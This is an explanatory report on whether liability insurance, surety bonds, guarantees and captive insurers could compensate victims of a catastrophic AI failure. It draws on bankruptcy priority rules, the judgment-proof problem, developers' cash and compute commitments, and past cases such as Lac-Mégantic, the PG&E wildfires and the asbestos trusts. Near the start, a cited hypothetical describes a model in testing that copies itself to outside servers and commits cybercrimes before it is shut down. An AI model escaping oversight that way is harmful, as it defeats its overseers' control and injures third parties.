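# Whether AI liability insurance and bonding can pay out after catastrophic failures

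## What has to happen before victims of an AI catastrophe are paid?

A company can use liability insurance or a surety bond to show in advance that money will be available to people it might injure. A liability insurer agrees to pay damages that the company comes to owe. Under a surety bond, a third party promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the company fails to meet an obligation. Governments often require one or the other before allowing anyone to carry on a risky activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives driving, construction and the transport of hazardous waste as examples.

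Legal scholars have recently asked whether the same tools could work for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The difficulty is the size of the possible losses. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, doubts that any single AI firm could cover losses on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A court can order a company to pay any amount, but victims may not receive it all if the company doesn't have the money.

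### From harm to payment

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a study by a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, describes a scenario in which a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Suppose the victims lose billions. Several things have to go right before they recover those losses, and most depend on people the victims have never dealt with.

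| What has to happen | What can go wrong | Questions that test it |
|---|---|---|
| A court holds the developer liable, or the developer settles | Victims cannot prove fault or causation | A matter for liability law; only a fund that pays without proof of fault avoids it |
| The award fits within the assets that victims can reach | The award is too big, or lenders take the assets first | What money stands behind AI developers today? What did victims recover when companies could not pay? |
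| A policy, bond or guarantee applies to this kind of harm | An exclusion (a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy) or an unmet condition | On what grounds can a solvent insurer refuse to pay? Do surety bonds and company guarantees pay when they are called? |
| Its limit is high enough | The parties chose a limit with ordinary lawsuits in mind | How much AI catastrophe risk could private capital carry? |
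| The payer is solvent | One event hits many policyholders together | When do insurers stay solvent after enormous losses, and when do they fail? |
| The money arrives in time | Appeals, disputes over cover, years in bankruptcy court | What did victims recover when companies could not pay? How have industry pools and government backstops performed? |

Two more questions apply to every row: what terms an insurance mandate must include for money to reach victims, and how much each AI proposal would pay out after losses of different sizes.

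A liability insurer owes nothing until its policyholder does, so more insurance cannot help victims if the policyholder isn't liable. Friedman proposes making the whole AI industry cover damages that a bankrupt developer cannot pay, but concedes that the scheme would be less effective if courts rarely find firms liable.

If the developer's assets can cover the award, insurance matters little to victims, since the developer can pay them either way. Trout describes insolvency as a de facto limit on liability, which matters for firms with considerable assets only in large catastrophes. What victims get in those cases depends on the later rows of the table.

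### Who promises what to whom

In liability insurance, the insurer promises the developer that it will pay what the developer legally owes to others, up to the policy limit, which is the most it will pay per claim or in total. Victims are not parties to this contract, so they normally have to win a judgment or settlement against the developer before the insurer pays them. The exception is where the law gives them a direct action, meaning a right to claim from the insurer itself. Once the insurer has paid, it bears the loss.

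In a surety bond, the surety promises to pay a beneficiary, often a government agency, up to a fixed sum if the developer fails to meet an obligation. The surety may then recover what it paid from the developer, which makes a bond closer to credit than to insurance. The surety does not expect to bear the loss, so it has good reason to study the developer's finances before signing. The beneficiary gains because the surety has to pay even if the developer can never pay it back.

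A guarantee is likewise made to the person who would receive the money, or to a regulator. In a parent guarantee, the developer's parent company promises to pay if the developer does not. In a bank guarantee, a bank makes the same promise and seeks reimbursement from its customer if it has to pay. The value of either guarantee depends on whether the guarantor can pay when the money is needed, and a parent company whose main asset is the failed developer may not have much.

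A captive is an insurance company that the developer owns, so its money belongs to the developer's corporate group, even though its certificates of insurance can look reassuring. Victims gain only what the captive holds beyond the reach of the group's other creditors, plus any reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy to cover part of their own losses). Trout is sympathetic to a carefully designed insurance mandate for frontier AI and would want it to bar pure captives.

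### Why lenders come first

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested, so victims who have exhausted a developer's assets normally cannot collect from its founders, investors or parent company. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", but victims cannot count on it. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that this means holding a shareholder, possibly a parent corporation, liable for the company's torts (wrongs such as negligence that entitle the injured person to damages). Shavell's 2005 article notes that firms can also sometimes shield assets from liability in advance.

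A US liquidation distributes a company's remaining assets in a set order. Secured lenders, who have a claim on particular property such as a data centre, get that property or its proceeds. The U.S. Code's *Distribution of property of the estate* governs the rest. Priority claims come next, including the costs of the bankruptcy and certain taxes and wages. Ordinary unsecured creditors, who usually include injured people as well as landlords and suppliers, then each receive the same fraction of what they are owed. Punitive damages rank below these claims, followed by interest for the time since the bankruptcy filing, and then shareholders. Victims who wait years for their share will therefore usually get no interest for the delay.

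A company that reorganises under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy law, instead of liquidating, can negotiate a different order of payment with its creditors, but judges have less freedom to change the order. *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp.*, a Supreme Court case that Willamette University (2017) summarises, arose because a bankruptcy court had approved payments to creditors at the top and bottom of the list and skipped those in the middle. A different order needs the consent of the creditors it affects, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp*. A judge therefore may not move injured people down the list without their agreement, or move them above the banks out of sympathy.

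*Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency* (Casey and Gurrea-Martinez, 2026) compared insolvency laws around the world and found that most, like US law, treat tort claims as ordinary unsecured claims. Spain is one of the exceptions. Countries can also rank other claims differently. France, India and Brazil, for example, put employees' wage claims ahead of secured lenders.

In bankruptcy, a bank with security is paid before accident victims, even though the bank agreed to take a risk and the victims did not. The standard defence is that security makes credit cheaper and easier to get, and that a well-financed firm is less likely to fail, which helps everyone with a claim on it. Bebchuk and Fried (1996) disputed this consensus in *The Uneasy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy*. They argued that a lender can charge more interest when its claim ranks lower, but a future accident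 victim cannot charge for the risk, so the borrower and the secured lender can strike a deal partly at the victim's expense. Defenders of the lenders reply that weaker security would make borrowing more expensive, and that requiring insurance is a better remedy than changing the ranking.

Casey and Gurrea-Martinez would keep secured lenders first by default, but they see a case for moving tort victims up in industries where firms may injure outsiders and are not legally required to insure, which describes AI development fairly well. Buccola and Macey (2021), in *Claim Durability and Bankruptcy's Tort Problem*, observe that a "super priority" for victims has broad academic support but has not yet produced legislation. They propose instead that injury claims follow a company's assets out of Chapter 11 unless the parties agree otherwise, so whoever acquired a failed developer's models would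 also take on the claims. Until one of these reforms happens, insurance and bonds have to make up for victims' low priority in bankruptcy.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a court awards victims $10 billion against a developer. The developer's property sells for $8 billion, but $5 billion of that goes to lenders who hold the property as security, which leaves $3 billion. The developer's insurer pays the full $300 million limit of its policy, and a surety pays the full $100 million of a bond. If there are no other creditors or bankruptcy costs, the victims receive $3.4 billion, or 34% of the award.

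Thirty of those cents come from the developer's own property, three from the insurer and one from the surety. The insurer therefore supplies under 9 percent of what the victims receive in this example, whereas liability insurers ordinarily make 90 percent of all payments to tort victims, by some estimates that Trout cites. To pay the victims in full with everything else unchanged, the policy limit would have to be $6.9 billion, 23 times the limit in the example.

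The order in which creditors are paid matters more here than the insurance does. If lenders and victims shared the $8 billion in proportion to their claims, victims would get 53 cents on the dollar from the developer's property instead of 30, and if victims were paid first, they would get 80. Unpaid suppliers' bills of $2 billion would reduce the victims' total from 34 cents to 29, because suppliers share the $3 billion with them.

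The $3 billion is also the least certain figure in the calculation. Much of an AI developer's worth may depend on future sales, which the disaster that produces the award could end. If lenders' claims took everything the developer had, the policy and the bond would together pay four cents on the dollar, or one cent if the policy excluded the disaster.

Legal costs would further reduce what victims receive. Shavell's 2005 article cites a 2002 study of the US tort system that found victims received only 42 percent of what defendants paid. The figure is old and covers ordinary litigation, so it is at best a rough guide to a mass disaster. Applied here, it would reduce the 34 cents to about 14.

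### The judgment-proof problem

The classic argument that even a prudent developer will not buy more insurance to cover such a large gap comes from Shavell's 1986 paper. It concerns judgment-proof firms, meaning those that cannot pay in full what they legally owe. Some writers keep the term for people with no assets, but Shavell also applies it to very rich companies that might cause more harm than they could pay for. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

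If a firm with $1 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in harm, the expected harm is $100 million. But the firm can lose at most its $1 billion, so its own expected cost is only $10 million. In general, if *p* is the probability of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the firm's assets, society's expected loss is *p* × *h*, while the firm's is *p* × min(*y*, *h*), where min means the smaller of the two. Harm beyond the firm's assets costs the firm nothing and falls on the victims.

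Full insurance at a fair price, one equal to the expected payout, would cost this firm $100 million. Nine-tenths of that premium would buy protection against losses that the firm would never have borne. Without insurance, the firm keeps $1 billion in 99 cases out of 100 and nothing in the other, an average of $990 million. With full insurance, it is sure of $900 million. If the firm cares only about its average result, it will therefore stay uninsured.

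Partial cover is no better for the firm. A $500 million policy would cost $5 million, and the firm would still be just as bankrupt after the accident. Its expected cost would rise from $10 million to just under $15 million. The victims would gain, because the money available to them after an accident would grow from $1 billion to almost $1.5 billion. This is the core of the case for compulsory cover, since the firm would be paying for a benefit that goes entirely to other people.

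Risk aversion only partly changes the result. Shavell shows that a risk-averse party buys no insurance when its assets are below a critical level and full insurance when they are above it, but this assumes that every accident causes the same loss. Where losses vary, as he acknowledges, a party may sensibly buy some cover, but much less than the worst case would require. Companies do buy insurance in practice, and Trout points out that large ones also value the claims handling and loss prevention that come with a policy. Trout also reports strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect in studies of environmental liability, though the basic theory omits much that could influence an AI developer, including competition and the wish to stay in business.

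Shavell describes two kinds of remedy for victims who would otherwise not be fully compensated. The first covers victims directly, through insurance they must carry themselves or a public fund. The second requires the injurer to hold insurance or a minimum of assets, or makes a richer third party liable as well. Writing again in 2005, Shavell thought the wish to compensate victims may well be the main reason such requirements exist, but doubted it was their best justification, because the legal system takes so much of the money before it reaches victims. His argument suggests that, without a requirement, a developer will insure against lawsuits it could survive and leave a catastrophe largely uncovered.

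## What money stands behind AI developers today?

The best-known figure for a frontier developer's AI insurance, OpenAI's, is disputed. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, working with the broker Aon, had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person told the newspaper that the figure was significantly lower, according to Dey, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits*. The newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might lose in the multibillion-dollar lawsuits it already faced.

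Anthropic's insurance limits do not seem to be public. In October 2026 an opinion article on Common Dreams urged the US Securities and Exchange Commission to delay Anthropic's stock market listing until the company disclosed what insurance it had. In its prospectus, published later that month, Anthropic warned investors that its insurance might be insufficient. It added that losses from a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

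The big developers also hold the usual corporate policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance, according to brokers cited in an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Directors' and officers' insurance, however, shields executives from personal liability and typically pays shareholders angry about a fall in the share price rather than victims.

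A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the top limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Much of this insurance covers AI that does its job badly. Munich Re, for example, insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated. Some policies pay only if a model listed in the policy was doing its listed job, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Such a policy presumably would not pay for harm done by a model that had copied itself to outside servers.

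Developers may not be able to buy more insurance. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." Nick Studer, who heads the insurance brokerage arm of Marsh, also said there was too little capacity, though he said this was changing. Both work in insurance and have some reason to exaggerate unmet demand. Anthropic's warning supports their account, although lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus to be pessimistic.

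Lewin-Smith's account fits Shavell's reasoning, because the leading developers are now rich enough to survive awards in the billions and so have their own money to protect. The Journal also reports that the policies insurers are selling to the big AI companies are also meant to reassure nervous regulators and investors, because even a small policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and will cover some of it.

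### Self-insurance and captives

With outside cover so limited, OpenAI has considered "self-insurance", setting aside investors' money to pay claims. It could have drawn on roughly $60 billion of investor funds at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Dey reports that OpenAI also discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, but doesn't say that it did so.

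Setting money aside inside the company doesn't by itself make victims better off. Unless a contract or a law restricts the money, the board can still spend it on chips and other creditors can still claim it. Money in a captive insurer would be harder to take out, because insurance regulators normally require captives to keep some capital. How much this helps victims depends on how much other creditors would otherwise have taken, which could be a lot given the computing bills described below.

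In September 2025 a federal judge in California gave preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had sued it over copyright. CSIS describes the money as coming from Anthropic's balance sheet, while Dey reports only that Anthropic was partly using its own funds. The exact split between its own funds and other sources was still unclear in May 2026, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026). An insurance policy as large as the one reported for OpenAI would have left $1.2 billion of the settlement uncovered.

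Anthropic could afford the settlement. It ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The settlement shows that a developer can pay a large claim with little help from insurers when it is solvent, has negotiated the amount and is still attracting customers. After an accident that killed people, a developer might not meet any of these conditions.

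### How much cash the developers have

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are probably the developers best able to pay a large award. Most of their income comes from advertising, software, shopping and cloud computing, and much of it would continue after an accident with an AI model. They can also raise sums few other companies can match. By June 2026 Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

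If a subsidiary built the model, victims normally could not collect from its parent company unless the parent was itself at fault or had guaranteed payment. Victims of an xAI model could face this problem because SpaceX owns xAI.

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). It held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, or $131.7 billion in all, more than six times what it had held six months earlier. Nearly all of this money came from investors. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total by then and had kept most of it, as the blogger thezvi observed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

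Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) includes in its total. Together these sums come to about $237 billion, ignoring whatever Anthropic has earned or spent since June. That would pay the $10 billion award in the worked example above more than 20 times, or cover damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina once.

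OpenAI has raised comparable amounts but is spending them much faster. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026), and by March it had raised $122 billion. In November it raised another $11 billion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*.

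OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts seen by Zitron (2026) and reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, and Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

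OpenAI is on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). If it had only the $122 billion to draw on, about $37 billion would be left at the end of 2027. That fits an earlier Financial Times report that the money would run out by 2028. The same report, summarised in CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), gave the company's own forecast that it will use up $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. OpenAI will therefore have to keep finding new investors, and someone it injures in 2026 who wins a final judgment in 2030 will collect from whatever the company has then.

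EconoFact notes that AI companies sued before they make a profit can pay only from venture funds and insurance. For a start-up with $20 million in the bank, a $50 million policy would exceed everything else victims could collect. For OpenAI, even the disputed $300 million is about 0.25% of what it raised in a single funding round. At today's limits, insurance matters most to people injured by small developers, but by Shavell's reasoning those developers have the least reason to buy it.

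### Who else has a claim on the cash

The cash is largely for computing power, and Anthropic has already promised much of it to suppliers. Its draft prospectus, which Reuters saw in September 2026, listed at least $518 billion of planned spending over a decade. The breakdown below comes from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic get out of it? |
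|---|---|---|
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | $161.2 billion | Largely not, except after a default |
| Google | $111.1 billion | No; it must pay the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110 billion | No; similar terms to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely yes, with 90 days' notice |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Terms not reported |

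The first four rows add up to about $414 billion, more than three times the cash and investments that Anthropic held in June. Larger totals have been published, including a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion cited in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating that tally as a measure of fixed liabilities because it mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen. The $414 billion total is the better guide to what Anthropic must pay, although it comes from a draft.

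These bills fall due over many years, and Anthropic expects to pay them out of growing sales. Its five biggest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the equipment arrives, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That is more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Revenue rose again in the third quarter, but if growth stalls, Anthropic could run short of money even without an accident. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so the rating agency evidently thinks default is a real possibility.

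OpenAI had no debt on 31 March 2026. It did have about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for computing power, which do not appear as debt on its balance sheet (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*). The company spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment that quarter because it rents most of what it uses. Once its cash is gone, there may be few data centres for a court to sell. The company would be left mainly with its models, its brand and its staff, who could leave.

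Under US bankruptcy law, a failed developer can usually walk away from contracts like these. The supplier then has a claim for its own loss, and unless it holds security, that claim ranks equally with the claims of injured people. The size of the loss depends on whether the supplier can find another customer. Suppose a developer has $200 billion in cash, owes victims $100 billion and has promised suppliers $400 billion, with no other creditors:

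- If the suppliers can rent all the computing power to others at the same price, they lose nothing and the victims are paid in full.
- If they can rent out only half, they claim $200 billion and everyone gets 67 cents on the dollar.
- If the accident has frightened customers away from AI generally and they can rent out none of it, they claim $400 billion and everyone gets 40 cents.

The worst accidents are the likeliest to produce the last result.

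Google, Amazon and Microsoft are both investors in Anthropic and suppliers to it. If Anthropic became insolvent, they would rank behind the victims as shareholders, but as suppliers they would share the available money with them, and their supplier claims could be several times bigger than the victims' claims.

### Why a high valuation does not pay claims

Anthropic's listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, but that figure doesn't show whether it could pay a $100 billion award. A valuation is the price of shares that belong to shareholders, and people with a claim against the company have no right to those shares. It can also change quickly. Although nothing had gone wrong, the shares fell from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close on the first day of trading. Using the same share count as the $1.5 trillion figure, that drop erased about $260 billion, more than all the cash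 Anthropic had.

A company can turn its valuation into money for victims by selling new shares or borrowing, but only while its business is worth more than it owes. Suppose a developer with no cash has an accident that leaves it owing victims $150 billion and reduces the value of its business from $1.5 trillion to $500 billion. Investors might still buy $150 billion of new shares, because once the victims were paid, they would own part of a business worth $500 billion. If the accident reduces the value of the business to $100 billion instead, nobody will buy, because investors would have to put in $150 billion to pay the victims and would own part of a business worth only $100 billion. The victims would then get at most the $100 billion business, and less if suppliers and lenders shared in it.

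A high valuation helps after an accident that customers are willing to forgive. If they aren't willing, Anthropic's customers could leave quickly. Five of them provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many of its customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. A government might also order the model offline, which would stop the revenue even if customers wanted to stay.

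Other developers might not be able to raise money either. Before Anthropic's listing, fears of an AI bubble had already pushed the Nasdaq down more than 11 percent since early October. An accident at one company could easily lower the value of its rivals, including any that faced claims from the same kind of failure.

### What business customers can recover

Even a developer with plenty of money may owe its business customers very little, because its contracts can cap its liability. CSIS describes how these caps leave the remaining risk with the businesses that use AI vendors' models, and how those businesses pass it on to consumers.

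A payments company might spend $2 million a year on an AI agent, only for a fault in the model to make the agent send $300 million to strangers. If the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, as is common in software contracts, the payments company recovers $2 million, less than one percent of its loss, even if the developer has $100 billion in the bank. If the payments company's own insurer covers the loss (the policy may exclude AI), the insurer can normally pursue the developer in its customer's place, but the same cap applies.

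The cap usually does not apply to people who never signed the contract. A person whose savings disappeared could sue the developer for the whole amount, but would have to prove that the developer was legally at fault. Suing the payments company might be easier. That company would then owe its customers everything they lost while collecting only $2 million from the developer, and could go bankrupt. Some contracts also contain indemnities, which Bloomberg Law lists among the ways companies can shift AI risk. These can require the business customer to reimburse the developer for outsiders' claims, so a developer that pays victims may try to recover the money from its customer.

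The caps do help victims who have no contract with the developer. Suppose a failure costs 10,000 business customers $10 million each and also injures many people outside those contracts. Without caps, the businesses could claim $100 billion from the same money the injured people need. With caps of $100,000 each, they could claim only $1 billion, which leaves far more for the injured.

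## What did victims recover when companies could not pay?

No frontier AI developer has faced a claim too big for it to pay, so the best evidence on what victims would receive comes from other industries. Victims in the four cases below recovered between a few cents on the dollar and everything they were owed. Three of the cases involve bankruptcies. In the fourth, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP stayed solvent and paid from its own resources.

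| Case | Size of claims | Liability insurance | Main source of money | Share paid | Time to payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos trusts | No reliable total | Varied by company | Bankrupt companies and their insurers | Median of 25% around 2010 | Six years from Johns-Manville's bankruptcy to the opening of its trust, longer for most claimants |
| Lac-Mégantic derailment, 2013 | C$694 million | C$25 million | Other defendants and their insurers | About 60% | Three years for most bereaved families |
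| PG&E wildfires, 2015–2018 | $19.6 billion | $2.2 billion for the 2017 and 2018 fires | PG&E's cash and shares | 71.25% | Nearly eight years from the last fire to the final payment |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | About $65 billion in total costs to BP | $0.7 billion, from BP's own captive | BP | What courts and settlements required | Months for the first claims, with instalments into the 2030s |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. The PG&E figure is a share of the value a trust assigned to each victim's losses. The asbestos figure is a share of standard amounts for each disease, and the Lac-Mégantic figure is a share of claims that nobody had finished checking.

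### A railway with C$25 million of insurance

On 6 July 2013, a parked oil train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. The hand brakes the driver had set provided about a third of the force needed to hold the train, according to the Quebec Court of Appeal's *Procureur général du Québec c. Compagnie de chemin de fer Canadien Pacifique* (2025).

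The railway, Montreal, Maine & Atlantic (MMA), was close to a textbook case of Shavell's judgment-proof firm, and it filed for bankruptcy a month after the disaster. MMA listed assets of $46.1 million, but the railway sold for $14.3 million and lenders had $40 million of secured claims, according to Claims Journal's *Montreal Maine Trustee Says Victims Reorganization Plan Not Serious* (2014). In June 2026 Quebec and a US rail agency were still negotiating over the last US$633,000 of the sale price, according to the *Forty-Second Report of the Monitor* (2026) by Richter, the accounting firm that a Quebec court appointed to monitor the bankruptcy.

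MMA's insurer did not dispute that its policy applied. In a court filing, XL Companies (2015) said they had been willing from the start to pay the full C$25 million, as long as nobody could sue them for more. But XL's lawyer read the policy as requiring payment on a first-come, first-served basis. The judge expected "chaos and a race to obtain judgments" if he let victims sue the insurer, according to a translation of his ruling filed by Keach (2015) in *Chapter 11 Trustee's Report on CCAA Proceedings*. He kept the lawsuits on hold so that everyone could share the money.

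The policy was worth less than four cents for each dollar of the C$694 million in claims, close to what insurance contributed in the worked example above.

Most of the money came from companies that did not run the train. Victims had also sued businesses involved in selling and transporting the oil, and about 25 companies and groups agreed to contribute to a fund. The fund reached C$460 million in December 2015, according to Richter's *Lac-Mégantic settlement fund complete and MMA plans effective today* (2015). In return, the bankruptcy plan barred anyone from suing the contributors over the derailment.

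The oil's seller, World Fuel Services (2015), agreed to pay US$110 million, nearly a third of the fund at that year's exchange rates. It expected its insurance to cover the full amount, according to RTTNews' *World Fuel Services Announces $110 Mln In Lac-Mégantic Settlement* (2015). If the insurance did cover it, World Fuel's insurers paid almost six times as much as the railway's.

Canadian Pacific, which had carried the oil for part of its journey before handing it to MMA, refused to contribute and won in court. After a trial of just over 60 days, a judge decided in 2022 that MMA and its driver were the sole cause of the derailment, and the Quebec Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2025. Some of the companies that settled might therefore have owed nothing if they had gone to trial, although World Fuel's position was weaker because it had understated how dangerous the oil was. The victims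 got most of their money because they settled before anyone knew how the case would end. Settling also let everyone avoid litigation that would probably have taken five to ten years, according to Richter's *Twenty-First Report of the Monitor* (2015).

By June 2016, nearly all the bereaved families had received money, according to Richter's *Lac-Mégantic* (2016). People with claims for injury or distress had received three-quarters of their expected payments, and owners of damaged property were still waiting. Richter's *Evolution of Distribution* (2018) reports that the fund had distributed 76.5 percent of its money by October 2018, and that almost all the rest was the Quebec government's share. The families' share was C$121.6 million, or about C$2.6 million for each person killed, according to Richter's *Thirty-Second Report of the Monitor* (2020).

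Nearly half the money went to governments, whose claims were mainly for what the disaster had cost them. Quebec later gave up C$39 million of its share. About C$20 million of that went directly to victims and the rest to local projects, according to Global News.

Professional fees also reduced what people received. The accountants and lawyers who ran the bankruptcies in Canada and the United States sought about C$30 million, or 7 percent of the fund. Lawyers for the class action sought a quarter of what their clients received. In May 2026 the monitor, Richter, still held C$17.3 million, mostly interest. Payment was delayed partly because the tax authorities wanted a tax slip for each recipient and Richter did not have the claimants' social insurance numbers.

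Canada changed its rules in 2015 to require railways to carry between C$25 million and C$1 billion of liability insurance, depending on how much dangerous cargo they move. Companies that ship crude oil also pay into a fund for losses above those amounts. MMA's policy was equal to the new C$25 million minimum, while C$1 billion would have covered every claim from Lac-Mégantic.

### Paying wildfire victims in shares

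PG&E, a California utility, had far more insurance than MMA but still ran out. Its power lines were linked to a series of wildfires, including the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The company's accounts show that insurance covered most of the cost of the smallest disaster but very little of the cost of the largest. The figures below are totals of the amounts PG&E recorded from 2016 to 2018.

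| Fire | Claims recorded | Insurance recoveries | Share insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butte, 2015 | $1.1 billion | $982 million | 89% |
| Northern California, 2017 | $3.5 billion | $842 million | 24% |
| Camp, 2018 | $10.5 billion | $1.38 billion | 13% |

These were early estimates. By June 2019, PG&E (2019) expected all three to cost $18.1 billion.

PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, less than three months after the Camp Fire, and agreed that December to a $13.5 billion settlement with fire victims. A new Fire Victim Trust would assess and pay their claims. PG&E supplied half of the settlement in cash, in three instalments that the trust lists in *About The Trust*. The other half was about 478 million PG&E shares, which made the victims part-owners of the company through the trust.

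PG&E's shares had to reach about $14 each for the settlement to be worth $13.5 billion. At their mid-2021 price of about $10, it was worth roughly $2 billion less. The trustee waited for a better price before selling, which delayed payments to victims. By 30 June the trust had paid only $436.4 million, or 3.2 percent of the promised total, according to *After years of deadly fires, PG&E again vows to do better*.

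The share price recovered while the trust waited, and in December 2023 the trust sold its last 67.7 million shares for $1.2 billion, nearly $18 each. That sale brought the total raised for victims to more than $14 billion, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Fire Victim Trust to issue new round of payments to PG&E wildfire claimants*.

The money still fell short of the victims' awards, which added up to $19.57 billion. The trust started by paying 30 percent of each award in March 2021 and raised the rate as more money came in. Its final payment, in October 2026, brought the rate to 71.25 percent, according to the Fire Victim Trust (2026). A family with a $500,000 award received $150,000 at the first rate and $356,250 in total. The last 1.25 percentage points followed a settlement with Davey Tree Services, one of several other companies the trust had pursued.

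If PG&E's shares had become worthless, the trust's $6.75 billion of cash would have paid only about 34 cents on the dollar, before expenses. Victims recovered more because PG&E was worth far more as a working utility than its equipment would have been if sold off. Its customers could not easily switch to another supplier, and California needed it to provide electricity. PG&E also left bankruptcy in time to join the state's Wildfire Fund, which helps utilities pay for later fires.

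### Asbestos trusts and people who are not yet ill

Johns-Manville, once the largest US asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with thousands of lawsuits against it and many more to come. Asbestos diseases usually appear decades after exposure, so nobody knew who most of the future claimants were. If Manville had divided its assets among people already ill, nothing would have been left for those who became ill later.

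Manville's answer was a trust that would pay both groups, and Congress wrote the approach into section 524(g) of the bankruptcy law in 1994. It works as follows, according to GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a study by the US Government Accountability Office:

1. The company files for bankruptcy, which halts the lawsuits against it.
2. The company and its creditors negotiate a plan that moves its asbestos claims, and assets to pay them, into a trust. A representative negotiates for people who may fall ill later.
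3. A court order sends all present and future asbestos claims to the trust, and the company carries on without them.
4. A claimant sends the trust medical and work records. The trust looks up a standard value for the disease and pays a percentage of it.

The percentage a trust pays depends on how much money it has and how many future claims it expects. If a trust values a cancer claim at $100,000 and pays 44 percent, the patient gets $44,000. The GAO found percentages ranging from 1.1 to 100, and cited a median of 25 percent from a 2010 RAND Corporation study. From 1988 to 2010, the trusts paid about $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims, or about $5,300 per claim. That average includes both fatal cancers and much milder conditions. It also understates what some people received, because someone exposed to several companies' products can claim from several trusts and sue companies that are still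 solvent.

Manville's own trust opened in 1988 and was soon short of money. Its chairman said that claimants had been waiting many years and that partial payment was "unfortunately necessary" (Los Angeles Times, 1994). The trust began paying 10 percent of each claim's value in 1995. It halved that rate in 2001, when it expected more claims than before, so people who fell ill later received half as much for the same disease.

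Some trusts still pay very little. The Celotex Asbestos Trust has paid 7 percent of each claim's value since June 2023, and the Leslie Controls Asbestos Personal Injury Trust has paid 6.25 percent since July 2025. Scarcella and Kelso's *Dubious Distribution* found that 21 of the 35 trusts operating in early 2008 had since cut their payments, to an average of 60 percent of the 2008 level. They wrote it for the legal reform arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses that asbestos victims sue, but one would expect low and falling percentages when more claims arrive than were first forecast.

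Insurers supplied part of the trusts' money, and asbestos claims brought some of them, notably at Lloyd's of London, close to ruin as well.

### BP could afford its disaster

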